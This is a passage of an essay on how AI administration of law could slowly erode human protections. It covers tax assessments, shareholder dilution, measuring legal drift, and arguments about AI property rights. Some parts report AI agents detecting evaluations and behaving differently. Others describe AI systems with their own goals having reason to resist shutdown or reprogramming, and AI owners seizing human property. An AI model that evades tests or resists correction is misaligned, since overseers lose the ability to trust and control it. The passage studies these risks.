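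These owners had agreed to sell for about $1 million an acre, and the discounts helped them. One owner's assessment fell by 98 percent because most of her land was valued as open space, at about $2,600 an acre. But the finance office chose to give the discounts. Without them, at the full $1.5 million an acre, a 5.7-acre property that the county had valued at $1.04 million the year before would have been valued at about $8.6 million.

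Whether the retired teacher is worse off depends on whether the assessor is right. If a developer will pay $5 million, she loses her home but can buy a better one elsewhere and live comfortably for the rest of her life. If no developer wants her lot, she owes tax on money she can never get. Land zoned only for houses has little value as a data center site unless buyers expect the city to rezone it.

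A higher assessment does not always mean a higher tax bill. Many American local governments decide how much money to raise before setting the rate, so if every property became ten times as valuable, the rate would fall to about a tenth. Data centers also pay tax. The Korea Times' *Data centers should lower homeowners' property taxes, not raise them* (2026) reports that homeowners' tax bills in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more than 250 data centers, have fallen by about 30 percent over the past decade.

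A homeowner's property tax bill can rise if the assessor accepts a low value for a local data center. Axios' *Data centers could score a break under next assessor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's appraisers valued one of its data centers in Northlake, near Chicago, at $250 million, while the county assessor included upgrades and equipment and valued it at $873 million. It also cites an estimate that an average Northlake homeowner would pay $2,000 less a year if data centers did not receive lower valuations and tax breaks. Large owners also contest their assessments. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Assessor’s Office Defends Higher Data Center Assessments at Appeal Hearings* describes one set of appeals in which owners of industrial property asked a review board for reductions of between 24 and 90 percent.

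Assessors have used statistical models to value houses for decades, so AI administration would require little change in how they do it. A better model could spot a wrong valuation that a busy official would miss. It could also find the most profitable use for every lot in a city, which officials have seldom had time to do.

### Caps and exemptions

Several American states already have rules that would protect the retired teacher. Texas law requires assessors to value a homestead, meaning the owner's main home, solely as a home, even if another use would be worth more, so her bill there would stay close to $5,000. Since 1978 California's constitution has limited the annual increase in a property's assessed value to 2 percent until someone buys or rebuilds it. After twenty years of 2 percent increases, she would owe about $7,430.

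These rules leave an assessor little to decide. A formalist AI system, like the ones that applied Kansas and Nebraska law exactly, would probably enforce them better than a human official with a budget to balance. The California cap is a percentage, so inflation does not weaken it.

An exemption of a fixed sum is weaker. In November 2026, 62 percent of Florida voters approved raising the homestead exemption for most local taxes, but not school taxes, from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028 (Commander, 2026, *Florida votes to slash property taxes as Amendment 3 passes*). If the full exemption applied to the retired teacher's whole bill, it would halve the original $5,000 bill but reduce the $50,000 bill only to $47,500. Inflation would shrink the exemption's value each year, as it has with the minimum wage, unless voters raised it again. The vote does show that homeowners can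 still change tax law openly in their own favor, as long as Florida's politicians need their votes.

Someone also has to decide who qualifies for a tax exemption. In Michigan, an assessor denied the Pung family the exemption for principal residences. The family won before the state's tax tribunal, but the assessor denied the exemption again, and they had to go to court, where they won a second time. They still owed $2,241.93 in property tax and refused to pay. Isabella County foreclosed on their home, which it had assessed at $194,400, and sold it at auction for $76,008.

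Some states let older owners postpone property tax until they sell or die. This would let the retired teacher stay, but at $50,000 a year she would owe $500,000 after ten years, before interest, which is the full value of the house as a home. She would still be the registered owner, but her heirs would get nothing from the house unless a developer bought it.

### What owners get when they lose the title

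The Pungs' case reached the U.S. Supreme Court over how much the county owed them. The Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", and the Court had held in 2023 that a county must return whatever an auction raises beyond the tax debt. Michael Pung wanted the difference between the debt and the home's market value. The justices unanimously rejected this in *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), holding that the auction price is the right starting point, "at least when the sale is fairly conducted". By that measure, the family would get $73,766.07. The buyer at the auction resold the house for $195,000 less than eighteen months later.

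The Court had practical reasons for not requiring compensation at market value. If a county sold a $100,000 house for $60,000 to collect a $20,000 debt, it would have to pay the owner $80,000, more than it received from the sale. Owners who get proper notice can usually avoid the auction by borrowing against the house or selling it themselves. The justices did not decide whether the county had treated the Pungs fairly, and sent the case back to the appeals court, which may consider that question. Karpchuk and Lycoyannis (2026), in *Pung v. Isabella County Clarifies the Post-Tyler Tax Foreclosure Landscape*, note that several justices found the facts troubling and stressed that owners can still challenge unfair procedures.

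The decision matters for the invented house because American courts almost never treat a tax as a taking. Suppose the retired teacher misses the deadline to appeal her assessment, stays in the house and pays nothing for three years. She owes $150,000 before interest. The county holds an auction, no developer bids, and the house sells for $200,000, which is 40 percent of the $500,000 it was worth as a house. She receives the remaining $50,000. The Pungs' home sold for a similar fraction of its assessed value.

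If the city instead took her house to build a road, it would normally owe her the full market value. But the Court noted in *Pung* that even then it has refused to make market value the only measure. It has also read "public use" broadly. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), five of nine justices let a Connecticut city take homes for a private development that was supposed to bring jobs. The developer never built it, and most states tightened their own laws in response to the ruling. The wording of the Fifth Amendment doesn't settle whether a project counts as public use, what the house was worth or whether a sale was fair, so someone must judge each of these.

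### Shareholders who own companies without controlling them

Many owners have already lost some of the rights that came with their title while keeping the title itself. A share usually gives its owner part of any dividend, a vote for the company's directors, and the right to sell the share. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the vote had become nearly worthless in large American companies. They wrote that an investor in such a company gave up control of his wealth and might become "merely recipient of the wages of capital". Renner had noticed much the same change in Europe a generation earlier.

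In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, Means (1931) explained how managers could go on choosing their own successors. The Pennsylvania Railroad's twenty largest shareholders together held 2.7 percent of its shares, and none of them was a director. A small shareholder could ignore the annual election or sign a proxy, which gave the vote to a committee chosen by management.

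In other companies, a small group used special shares to gain voting power. In 1929 the utility company Cities Service sold a million preferred shares to the firm of H. L. Doherty at their face value of $1 each. Each carried one vote, while an ordinary share carried a twentieth of a vote. For $1 million, Doherty's firm got 27 percent of the votes in a company with assets of about $1 billion. The nearly 378,000 ordinary shareholders kept their shares, but their votes now meant very little.

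Means classified the 200 largest American companies outside finance and concluded that managers controlled 44 percent of them, which held 58 percent of the group's combined wealth. Later researchers found that this overstated how far control had passed to managers. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, points out that Berle and Means had direct evidence for only 21 of the 88 companies they placed under management control. A 1940 federal study, backed by the power to compel companies to provide data, found that only 61 of the top 200 had no dominant owner. The separation of ownership from control became normal only after the Second World War, when founding families sold their shares or their holdings shrank.

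Even then, ownership was more concentrated than people came to believe. Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, examined a representative sample of listed companies and found that 96 percent had large shareholders, who together owned an average of 39 percent of the stock. Ownership has since become more concentrated among investment institutions. Lewellen and Lewellen (2021), in *The ownership structure of U.S. corporations*, report that in 2017 the five largest institutions held an average of 27.6 percent of a company, weighted by company size, and the top 25 held 49.8 percent.

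Those institutions mostly invest other people's savings. Someone with a pension in an index fund, which buys every company in a stock market index, benefits from the profits of hundreds of companies but usually doesn't vote in any of them. Cheffins expects such funds to leave managers largely alone, because the funds compete on low costs and supervising companies is expensive. He thinks shareholders can still broadly be described as owners without control.

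AI has begun to take over some shareholder voting. In January 2026 JPMorgan Asset Management, which manages more than $7 trillion for its clients, replaced the outside firms that had advised it on how to vote with an internal AI-driven platform called Proxy IQ, according to Fortune (2026). The bank described itself as the first major investment firm to stop relying on such advisers for its American votes, Banking Dive reports. JPMorgan is still legally responsible for how it votes, and critics of the old advisers had complained that two firms influenced too many elections. But if other asset managers adopted systems built on the same model, the risks of a legal monoculture would extend to board elections.

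American shareholders did well in the twentieth century despite losing control of their companies to managers, earning more than 6 percent a year after inflation. Managers had reason to pay dividends and raise the share price because they wanted investors to buy new shares, feared that a rival would take over a badly run company, and often owned shares themselves. Shareholders could also sue directors who stole from them. This history suggests that owners can lose control for generations and keep the income, as long as the people in control need them or fear a court. Companies run by AI systems with plenty of capital of their own would need small investors less.

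The distinction also affects plans to share the wealth that AI creates. The research organization Epoch AI compares a basic income, a state investment fund and shares that each citizen owns directly. With a basic income, people would have control only by voting for a government that taxes and regulates companies. If they owned shares, they could vote on how companies are run and would receive dividends even if a company moved abroad. But shareholders have been signing away their votes for nearly a century, so it is doubtful how much citizens would use that control.

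### A stake that shrinks every year

In a second invented example, a woman owns 10,000 of a company's 1 million shares, or 1 percent. The company is worth $100 million, so her shares are worth $1 million. Every year the directors issue enough new shares to other investors to reduce her percentage by 5 percent of its current size. After 20 years she still has all 10,000 shares, but they make up only about 0.36 percent of the company (1 percent × 0.95^20).

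Whether she loses money depends on the price of the new shares. In the first year the company issues about 52,600 of them. If it sells them for $100 each, it receives $5.26 million, and her smaller percentage of a richer company is still worth $1 million. If it gives them away, its existing value is spread over more shares and she loses 5 percent. At prices in between, her yearly loss is 5 percent multiplied by the discount, so she would lose 2.5 percent a year if the company sold new shares at half their value. The following figures assume that the company does not otherwise grow or shrink.

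| Price of new shares, compared with their real value | Her loss each year | Value of her shares after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Full value | none | $1,000,000 |
| Half | 2.5% | about $603,000 |
| One-tenth | 4.5% | about $398,000 |
| Nothing | 5% | about $358,000 |

Her share of the votes falls to 0.36 percent in every row. She never had much influence with 1 percent, but suppose humans together own 60 percent of the company and AI-run firms buy all the new shares. Human shareholders lose their majority in the fourth year, even if the firms pay full price every time. The new majority can then elect the directors who set the price of the next issue. So a fair price in the early years protects people's wealth, but not their power to insist on a fair price later.

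Some legal protections address this directly. In Britain, a company that sells new shares for cash must first offer them to existing shareholders in proportion to what they own. Shareholders can waive this right, and listed companies routinely ask them to do so for part of their capital. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, shareholders have such a right only if the company's charter grants it. Using the right requires little judgment, but it does require money. To keep her 1 percent, the woman would have to spend about $53,000 in the first year, and someone who lives on her dividends might have to sell some of her existing shares to raise it.

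The New York Stock Exchange generally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing shares, with exceptions for public sales and for sales at or above the market price. A company that issues about 5 percent a year could stay below that limit indefinitely.

Other remedies depend on someone's judgment of what is fair. Delaware law accepts the directors' valuation of what the company received for new shares as conclusive unless there was actual fraud, though shareholders can still sue directors who put their own interests first. British courts can order a majority that has treated a minority unfairly to buy the minority's shares at a price the court sets. Insolvency law can cancel shares if a company is valued at less than it owes. When the car rental company Hertz went bankrupt in 2020, early rescue plans left shareholders with nothing.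 After travel recovered and rival investors bid against each other, shareholders received more than $1 billion.

Judges' valuations can also differ widely from the market's. In 2013, the founder of Dell and his partners bought out the computer company's other shareholders for $13.75 a share. Some of those shareholders asked a Delaware court to set the fair value, and the trial judge decided on $17.62. The state's supreme court overturned that decision in 2017 because the judge had given too little weight to the market price and the deal price.

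Both sides in such cases hire expensive experts, so a shareholder with a few thousand dollars at stake rarely has a reason to sue alone. AI could make a good valuation cheap enough for her to challenge an unfair price. But under a legal monoculture, the court's valuation would probably match the directors'.

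## Whether small changes add up, and how they could be measured

The shareholder whose stake shrank by 5 percent a year could calculate what she would own after twenty years because she knew the rate and knew that each loss was taken from what remained after the last. Nobody knows how fast AI administration changes legal decisions, or whether those changes build on one another. If they do, even a slow rate could eventually remove a protection. Otherwise, AI would unsettle a few cases each year and leave the rest unchanged.

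### A fixed set of cases

A government could measure whether small changes add up by keeping a set of *reference cases*, each a written dispute with all its evidence, and having the legal system decide the same set again every year. Drift is the share of cases whose outcome differs from the first year's. Adverse drift is the share that changed against humans minus the share that changed in their favor. If 60 of 1,000 cases change against humans and 20 change in their favor, drift is 8 percent and adverse drift is 4 percent. If 40 change each way, drift is still 8 percent but adverse drift is zero, meaning the courts have become less predictable but no harsher on humans overall.

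The set has to be large. With 1,000 cases, chance could move the 4 percent figure by almost two percentage points either way. With 100 cases and the same proportions, chance could move it by more than five points, so the result would be indistinguishable from no adverse drift.

Before anyone sees the results, the designers also have to decide what counts as a change against humans. That is easy when a tenant sues an AI-run firm, but harder when the landlord is a person, as many are. The designers might count only whether the person a rule protects still gets the protection.

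Fixed cases miss policy drift because their facts never change. A reference case about a worker on the federal minimum wage would yield $7.25 an hour every year, however much prices rose. The retired teacher's tax bill would stay at $5,000 because her house in the reference case would always be worth $500,000. Detecting this drift would require a second set of cases, with prices, rents and typical parties updated each year.

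### What each round starts from

Suppose that each round of decisions changes 2 percent of yes-or-no outcomes. The total after fifty rounds depends on where each round starts.

If the court goes back to the original text every time, each round departs from that text in about 2 percent of cases, and the drift doesn't accumulate. If each round builds on the last and no change is ever reversed, 98 percent of the remaining unchanged cases stay unchanged in each round, so drift after fifty rounds is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent.

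Changes might also go either way at random, so that a changed case has a 2 percent chance of changing back each round. Each round then multiplies the existing drift by 0.96 and adds 2 percentage points. After fifty rounds, the drift is (1 − 0.96^50)/2, or about 43.5 percent, and it can never exceed 50 percent.

| Assumption | Drift after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
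| Every round returns to the original text | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Rounds build on each other, changes go either way | 2% | 17% | 43.5% |
| Rounds build on each other, no change is reversed | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| No change is reversed, but only a tenth of cases can change | 2% | 9% | 10% |

Random changes to decisions can hurt humans even if the changes favor neither side. If humans won 70 percent of the reference cases in the first year, there are more wins to reverse than losses. After fifty rounds of changes, adverse drift would be about 17 percent.

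None of these assumptions is realistic. Courts seldom go back to the bare text, because a phrase like "reasonable notice" gives them almost no guidance, and a new AI model could read the same text differently. Appeals courts, legislatures and lawyers who find an old precedent sometimes reverse changes. Changes also aren't random, because one decision influences similar cases, and a party with money will keep pushing in the same direction.

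The least realistic assumption may be that every case is equally likely to change. In the last row of the table, only a tenth of cases are doubtful, and each of those has a 20 percent chance of changing per round. Drift in the first year is the same, but it then levels off at 10 percent, so a measurement from one year cannot predict the next fifty. That 10 percent limit could rise if decisions in doubtful cases made once-clear cases doubtful, as happened to the family's apartment lease once most leases were for server space.

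### Text passed through AI models many times

Researchers have tested whether errors accumulate in ordinary text by feeding language models their own output. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate documents from English into another language and back 100 times. One news item originally reported that a truck driver was fined after his load of stone slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus had received the fine, and after fifty the bus was receiving compensation.

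Translation through French did far less damage. Stricter instructions also helped. When the researchers set the model's randomness close to zero, accuracy slipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash pass on a short news article about library renovations 100 times in a row. Of the 26 details they tracked, 8.8 survived on average. Most of the loss came in the first 20 rounds, after which the text hardly changed. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedged statements were gone after one round. In another test, an article presented three views on data privacy, and on average fewer than one remained at the end. People who read the final versions found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts.

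The instruction in these tests to share "the important parts" encourages cutting, and a court would presumably ask for more care. But the qualifications that disappeared first resemble the parts of a legal rule that protect people in unusual situations. For example, "The landlord may end the tenancy if the rent is late" is easier to pass on than the same rule with an exception for landlords who have accepted late rent before.

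*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, a Microsoft Research study by Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), tested editing instead of retelling. The researchers gave 19 models pairs of edits, the second of which should undo the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content.

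The losses built up more slowly than a constant rate would imply. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3 percent of a document's content after the first pair of edits, 71.5 percent after ten pairs, and about 59 percent after fifty, when the losses had still not stopped. At the rate of the first pair, it would have preserved 56 percent after ten pairs and 5 percent after fifty.

Laban and colleagues also found that about 80 percent of the damage came from occasional large failures that each lost at least a tenth of the document. Someone who checked a few edits at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

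Newer models make far fewer of these mistakes. In sixteen months, the share of content that OpenAI's models preserved after 20 edits rose from 14.7 percent to 71.5 percent, and nearly all the models tested could already edit Python code without loss. So drift from copying errors will probably become rare. But better copying would not have helped the tenant in the lease example, because each decision in that chain could have quoted the previous one perfectly.

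### Many courts using one model

Kolt thinks a legal monoculture is likely because the leading models perform noticeably better than the rest, so most legal agents will probably use one of them. The same model could then draft legislation and write judicial opinions. Kolt expects the resulting legal doctrine to be "bias-prone and brittle", however intelligent the agents are.

Small changes are more likely to last when institutions all use the same AI model. If fifty courts use independent AI systems, and each system changes its answer to 2 percent of legal questions in a year, then on a typical question one court departs from the old answer and forty-nine keep it. If all fifty courts use the same model, they all change their answers to the same 2 percent of questions. The number of changed decisions is the same either way, but only the independent systems produce the disagreement between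 courts that alerts an appeals court.

GPT-5 and Claude gave opposite advice about breaking contracts, so today's models are not a full monoculture. But all the models in Hoffman's test had five mistakes in common, which suggests that different models can still share the same weaknesses. One advantage of monoculture is that a mistake found in one court can be fixed in all of them at once.

### AI decisions as precedent and training data

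A court's AI system will search earlier decisions before drafting a new one, and in time it will have written many of those decisions itself. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested a similar feedback loop with web pages. They work at a marketing company, and their questions were mostly ones marketers care about, such as who the best video streamers are. They gave a model a set of web pages and had it answer a question ten times. Then they turned one or more of its answers into articles, added these to the pages, and repeated the process.

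In 79.6 percent of 1,528 simulations, the model came to give essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when the researchers added none of the model's own articles. The model cited its own articles more often than other sources, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Answers to 23 percent of the questions comparing products, people or places became uniform after a single article replaced one of the original pages.

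When Druck and Smith ran one question nine times from the same starting point, different names survived each time. This variation is more worrying than uniformity alone, since courts are supposed to settle on one answer. If courts worked this way, the accepted length of "reasonable notice" could depend on which decisions happened to enter the database first. The simulation lacked safeguards that real courts have, including appeals and a losing side with every reason to bring up the forgotten answer. It also included no new human writing as the rounds went on.

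Later models will also be trained on AI-written opinions. Early researchers warned of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get steadily worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed this research and found eight definitions of the term. They argue that the most alarming results come from experiments that discarded the original data after each generation. When the original data remain in the training set, error does not grow without limit. The law reports will be kept, so law more closely resembles the experiments that retained the original data.

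Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the rare examples in their training data, though they can't say how many. In law, a rare example might be the one decision that excused a tenant because she had been in the hospital. Keeping old decisions in a library helps only if the system retrieves them. A search that returns the ten most similar recent cases could leave out a century of human decisions, even if all of them are still stored.

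For the same reason, a court could not prevent drift by refusing to update its model. An unchanged model would still search a library that gradually filled with its own decisions. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on how AI text changes a community's language, points out that people's reuse of machine-written text can have effects without any retraining.

A small version of the loop already exists outside the courts. Kolt notes that Anthropic credits several Claude models as co-authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behavior, and that they wrote the first drafts of many passages.

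Nobody appears to have measured cumulative drift in law, in real courts or in a simulation with a fixed set of cases. The 2 percent rate used above is therefore an assumption. Posner and Saran's experiments, including the one in *Silicon Formalism*, compared judges and models on the same case without feeding any decision back into later ones. *Law in Silico* (2025) describes a simulated society in which language models act as legislature, court and enforcer. The legislature revises the rules after reviewing disputes, but this changes their wording, so it is ordinary lawmaking rather than drift.

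The missing experiment would not be expensive. Druck and Smith's simulations often cost $5 or more per question. A researcher could start with a library of fifty human decisions on reasonable notice, have a model search it to decide new cases in sequence, add each decision to the library, and test the model on the reference cases after every round. Comparing the results with those of a second model that could search only the human decisions would show how much of the change came from the first model's use of its own earlier decisions.

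### Replaying old cases

Anyone who replays reference cases has to separate drift from ordinary inconsistency. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), two AI models rewrote American consumers' complaints about banks and lenders in 36 styles, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what each customer should get. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 percent of the time, depending on the system.

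That is more than the 2 percent a year assumed above, so a court could measure several percent of "drift" in a system that had not changed. The court can avoid this by having the system decide every case many times in the first year, in several wordings, and counting as drift only later change that exceeds this normal variation. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) takes this approach to AI systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, comparing repeated runs on one collection with runs on a changed one.

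Averages can also hide the problem. In Priest's main test, complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or wealthier people got slightly better results, but the share who received money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. An audit that compared only these groups would have found little wrong, even though individual customers were winning or losing money because of how they phrased a complaint.

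Replays can also go wrong when a statute has changed. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026), nine model setups each got more than 70 percent of cases right under the current version of a law, but fewer than 25 percent when an older version applied. A model replaying a case from 2020 might therefore apply the law of 2026, and the change in the statute would look like drift.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real change in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, got all twenty cases on two settled topics right, but only seven of ten involving a 2018 amendment. A system like that could show no drift because it had failed to apply a new law. It would therefore make sense to test for drift mainly with rules whose text has stayed the same, and to add some cases in which an amendment should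 change the result.

The system may also detect that it is being tested. Kolt cites evidence that AI agents often detect evaluations and behave differently as a result. A set of cases reused every year would be especially easy to recognize, particularly if it had leaked into the training data. Auditors could keep the cases secret and change the names and dates, but outsiders would then have to trust the auditors.

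Even a secret test of the software would not measure the outcomes people get, because a human judge may still change the draft. Measuring those outcomes would require having judges review drafts in some of the reference cases under their usual time pressure, without knowing which cases were tests.

### Comparing versions of a model

When a court replaces its AI model, it can run both versions on the same cases and look at every difference. Comparing only their overall accuracy would miss many of these differences. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. With one set of instructions, GPT-5 Mini got wrong 28 percent of the judgments that GPT-4o Mini had got right.

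Changes can also partly cancel out in an overall score. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of contract documents, a small Claude model changed 15 of its 90 judgments when the researchers altered the surrounding request but kept the question the same. Twelve changes were for the worse and three for the better, so accuracy fell by ten percentage points although almost 17 percent of the judgments had changed. The larger figure matters more to people who have planned around the old answers.

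If courts knew beforehand which cases an update would change, humans could check those first. But *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which individual cases a model will do worse on after an update, so courts would have to run the whole set every time.

Courts would also need to keep old versions of the models they use. OpenAI had already retired the model from the prenuptial agreement test when Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat it. A court could require its supplier to preserve a working copy of every model the court had used, along with a dated copy of the case library. It could then run the old model on the new library and the new model on the old library to find out whether a change came from the software or from the accumulated precedents. These comparisons would not reveal a bias that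 the first model already had.

### Panels of people

A panel of judges or jurors could provide an independent comparison by deciding the reference cases without AI, but people's standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models. They looked only at models that had not changed, yet the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers started out harsher than earlier ones.

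The voters' choice between the two answers was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues could also remove most of the drift in one model's ratings by using votes on other unchanged models as a reference.

Judging a chatbot's answer is very different from judging an eviction, but the results suggest how to use a panel. Its members could compare this year's decision with the first year's, without knowing which was which, and say which one treated the tenant better. Their answers should be more stable than if they were asked whether three days' notice is reasonable. But the panel would be expensive. If each of 1,000 cases needed about 30 people, as in the study of insurance policies by Purushothama and colleagues, every round would require about 30,000 judgments.

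### Reading the published reasons

Published reasons take much less work to examine, and they cover real cases. An auditor could count how often housing decisions mention the time a tenant needs to find another home. If that consideration disappeared from the opinions over ten years, the auditor would have a warning, perhaps before many outcomes had changed. The auditor could also trace citations back and count the steps between a new decision and the statute, or the last precedent that a human wrote. AI makes both checks practical across millions of decisions.

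A decision can match its published reasons, as Fuller required, and still add slightly to a long drift in the law's substance. Human judges often left sympathy out of their opinions, so if it disappeared from decisions, the text might not show the change. If AI-written reasons resemble the retold articles that Ghafouri and Ferrara tested, people may also trust them more as they lose content.

The mix of cases would also change. If strict enforcement led landlords to sue over a single late payment, tenants would lose more often even if courts decided every type of case as before. Reference cases avoid this problem because their facts stay fixed, so auditors would need them as well as data on real outcomes.

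### Changes that people would accept

People want some drift in a legal system. After the hyperinflation of 1923, German courts changed the effect of an old clause to let creditors demand more, because money had lost its value. If online listings let every family find a new home within two weeks, a court could sensibly shorten a month's notice. Without any drift, a legal system would keep applying its original assumptions after they had stopped being true.

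The panel could help separate such changes from the rest. Suppose adverse drift in the courts reaches 4 percent, while a panel deciding the same cases, with the same information about present conditions, has moved 1 percent against humans. Changing public standards would then not explain the other 3 percentage points. The comparison is weaker if people learn their standards from the courts, as Re and Solow-Niederman's argument about codified justice would suggest. For example, panel members who had grown up with one-hour notice periods might see nothing wrong with them.

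A legal system could also let its law develop but check it periodically against the law humans wrote. Every five years, a court could decide the reference cases again using only human-written statutes and precedents, then publicly justify or reverse each difference from current outcomes. If 2 percent of outcomes changed each year and the court reversed every change it could not justify, unjustified drift would never get much above 10 percent. The court would need people who could still do this work without the AI system, and a legislature willing to pay for them.

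Someone also has to choose the first year, and the measure treats that year's outcomes as the standard. A set of voter registration cases from Louisiana in 1910 would probably have shown almost no adverse drift for the next thirty years, because registrars were already turning away nearly every Black applicant.

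## Whether AI systems that need the law would keep its protections for humans

Louisiana's registrars wanted to move the law in a particular direction. AI systems that prepare judgments may have no such aim, and drift that helped humans about as often as it hurt them would do much less damage than drift that nearly always hurt them. The direction of drift depends on who gains when a rule changes, who loses, and whether the losers can stop the change. The shared-law argument is that AI systems would also lose if the law decayed, and would be strong enough to defend it.

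### Humans as retirees

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after asking his students what kind of robots they would want. Most wanted robots that were stupid, short-lived and easy to kill. At a workshop around the same time, two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that giving them the right values was very important.

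Hanson thought the experts were worrying about the wrong thing. People who had to emigrate would choose a country for its cheap goods, work that used their skills, and safety from theft and violence, rather than for its residents' answers to a survey about values. Once robots far surpass humans, he argues, people will be more like retirees choosing a country, with few skills to sell, and will mostly care whether the locals respect their property. If the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human savings should buy "a comfortable if not central place" in the robots' world. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, Hanson adds that trade, contracts and treaties already let people live peacefully with foreigners who think differently.

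Matthew Barnett applied the idea to individuals in January 2025, in a comment on the forum post announcing the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He argued that any one person is far weaker than everyone else combined, who could easily kill or rob her. She does not live in fear because the law protects her, and Barnett thinks it could protect humans from stronger AI systems in the same way. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), he had already proposed giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they would have less reason to deceive people and could pursue their goals openly.

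Another commenter, Ian Turner, replied that AI systems would probably invest better than humans and end up owning everything. Suppose humans start with 90 percent of all capital and earn 5 percent a year, AI systems earn 10 percent, and everyone reinvests their earnings. After fifty years humans would own only 47 percent, but they would be more than eleven times as rich as before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that people could also have AI invest for them, although only a small fraction of people would have enough capital to live on. A shrinking share of the world's wealth is therefore not adverse drift in itself, but it is dangerous because whoever owns the rest may also decide what the human share entitles its owners to.

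In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that AI systems should have legal rights. Under current law, an AI system with goals of its own belongs to a company, which has reason to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI system therefore has reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other, even though both would be better off at peace. A peace treaty would not help, since after a serious breach nobody would be left to sue. But ordinary contracts could help, once AI systems had the right to make and enforce them. If humans trade computing power for a cancer cure, both sides gain, and the prospect of many more trades becomes worth more than disabling the other side.

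This requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect they will for longer than many people think, because an AI system whose time is extremely valuable may leave less valuable tasks to humans even if it could do them better.

Guive Assadi drops that assumption in *The case for AI property rights*. He thinks humans could live entirely on rent and dividends and still be safe, because robbing them would frighten other owners. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan asked why an AI system that still did useful work would worry about what happened to humans who did none. Assadi replied that newer systems would eventually replace it too, leaving it with savings and no work, like the humans. It would then regret having helped set the precedent that idle owners may be robbed. The very best AI systems might have nothing to fear, but the weaker ones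 they employed could stop working or demand higher wages if humans were robbed.

The argument holds only if there are many AI systems of different abilities and none can manage without the others. Assadi puts the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Much of the remaining risk is that one system, or a close-knit group, quickly outgrows the rest of the economy.

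### Whether AI owners would see themselves in human owners

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's. Humans did not respect the property of dodos, and until fairly recently they did not respect that of many other peoples. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that he is a thief and refuses to do business with him. AI systems might also be able to check each other's honesty by inspecting each other's minds, in which case they would not need to judge one another by how they treated humans.

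Assadi answers that people do not trade with hens because hens cannot understand an offer, whereas humans can, and would already be part of the legal system when AI systems joined it. He compares humans to a beach ice cream seller who cannot understand Amazon's contracts and software but has no reason to fear that Amazon will take his cart. Assadi also doubts that mind-reading will replace reputation, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves.

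The interview with Filan tested this answer on a protection that animals arguably do understand, not being killed. People who expect powerful AI have a reason to set a good example by sparing weaker creatures, yet Filan guessed that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi pointed out that animals kill too, so they are not keeping their side of any bargain, and that most people have never thought about setting such an example. He added that perhaps he should go back to being vegetarian. This evidence is slight and informal, but it suggests that the fear of being next does little to change how people treat creatures they regard as a different kind.

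German history suggests the same about humans. Assadi invokes the pastor Martin Niemöller, known for the lines that begin "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first, and turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. In the 1930s, most non-Jewish business owners did not see the robbery of Jewish owners as a threat to themselves, and many bought the companies cheaply. Ernst Fraenkel, a labor lawyer who fled Berlin in 1938, described the result in *The Dual State* (1941). Courts kept enforcing contracts and property rights for most businesses, which needed predictable law, while the regime did as it liked with Jews and political opponents.

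Assadi attributes the Holocaust to an irrational ideology, which he does not expect AI systems to share. But the example is still relevant because most bystanders, who themselves depended on secure property, watched an open seizure without alarm. They could tell that they did not belong to the targeted group. If human property were seized, AI owners could likewise tell that they were not human. Separating human property from AI property would be harder if humans and AI systems owned most companies together, as they might after the gradual transition Assadi expects.

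### Whether fear of being next would stop slow reinterpretation

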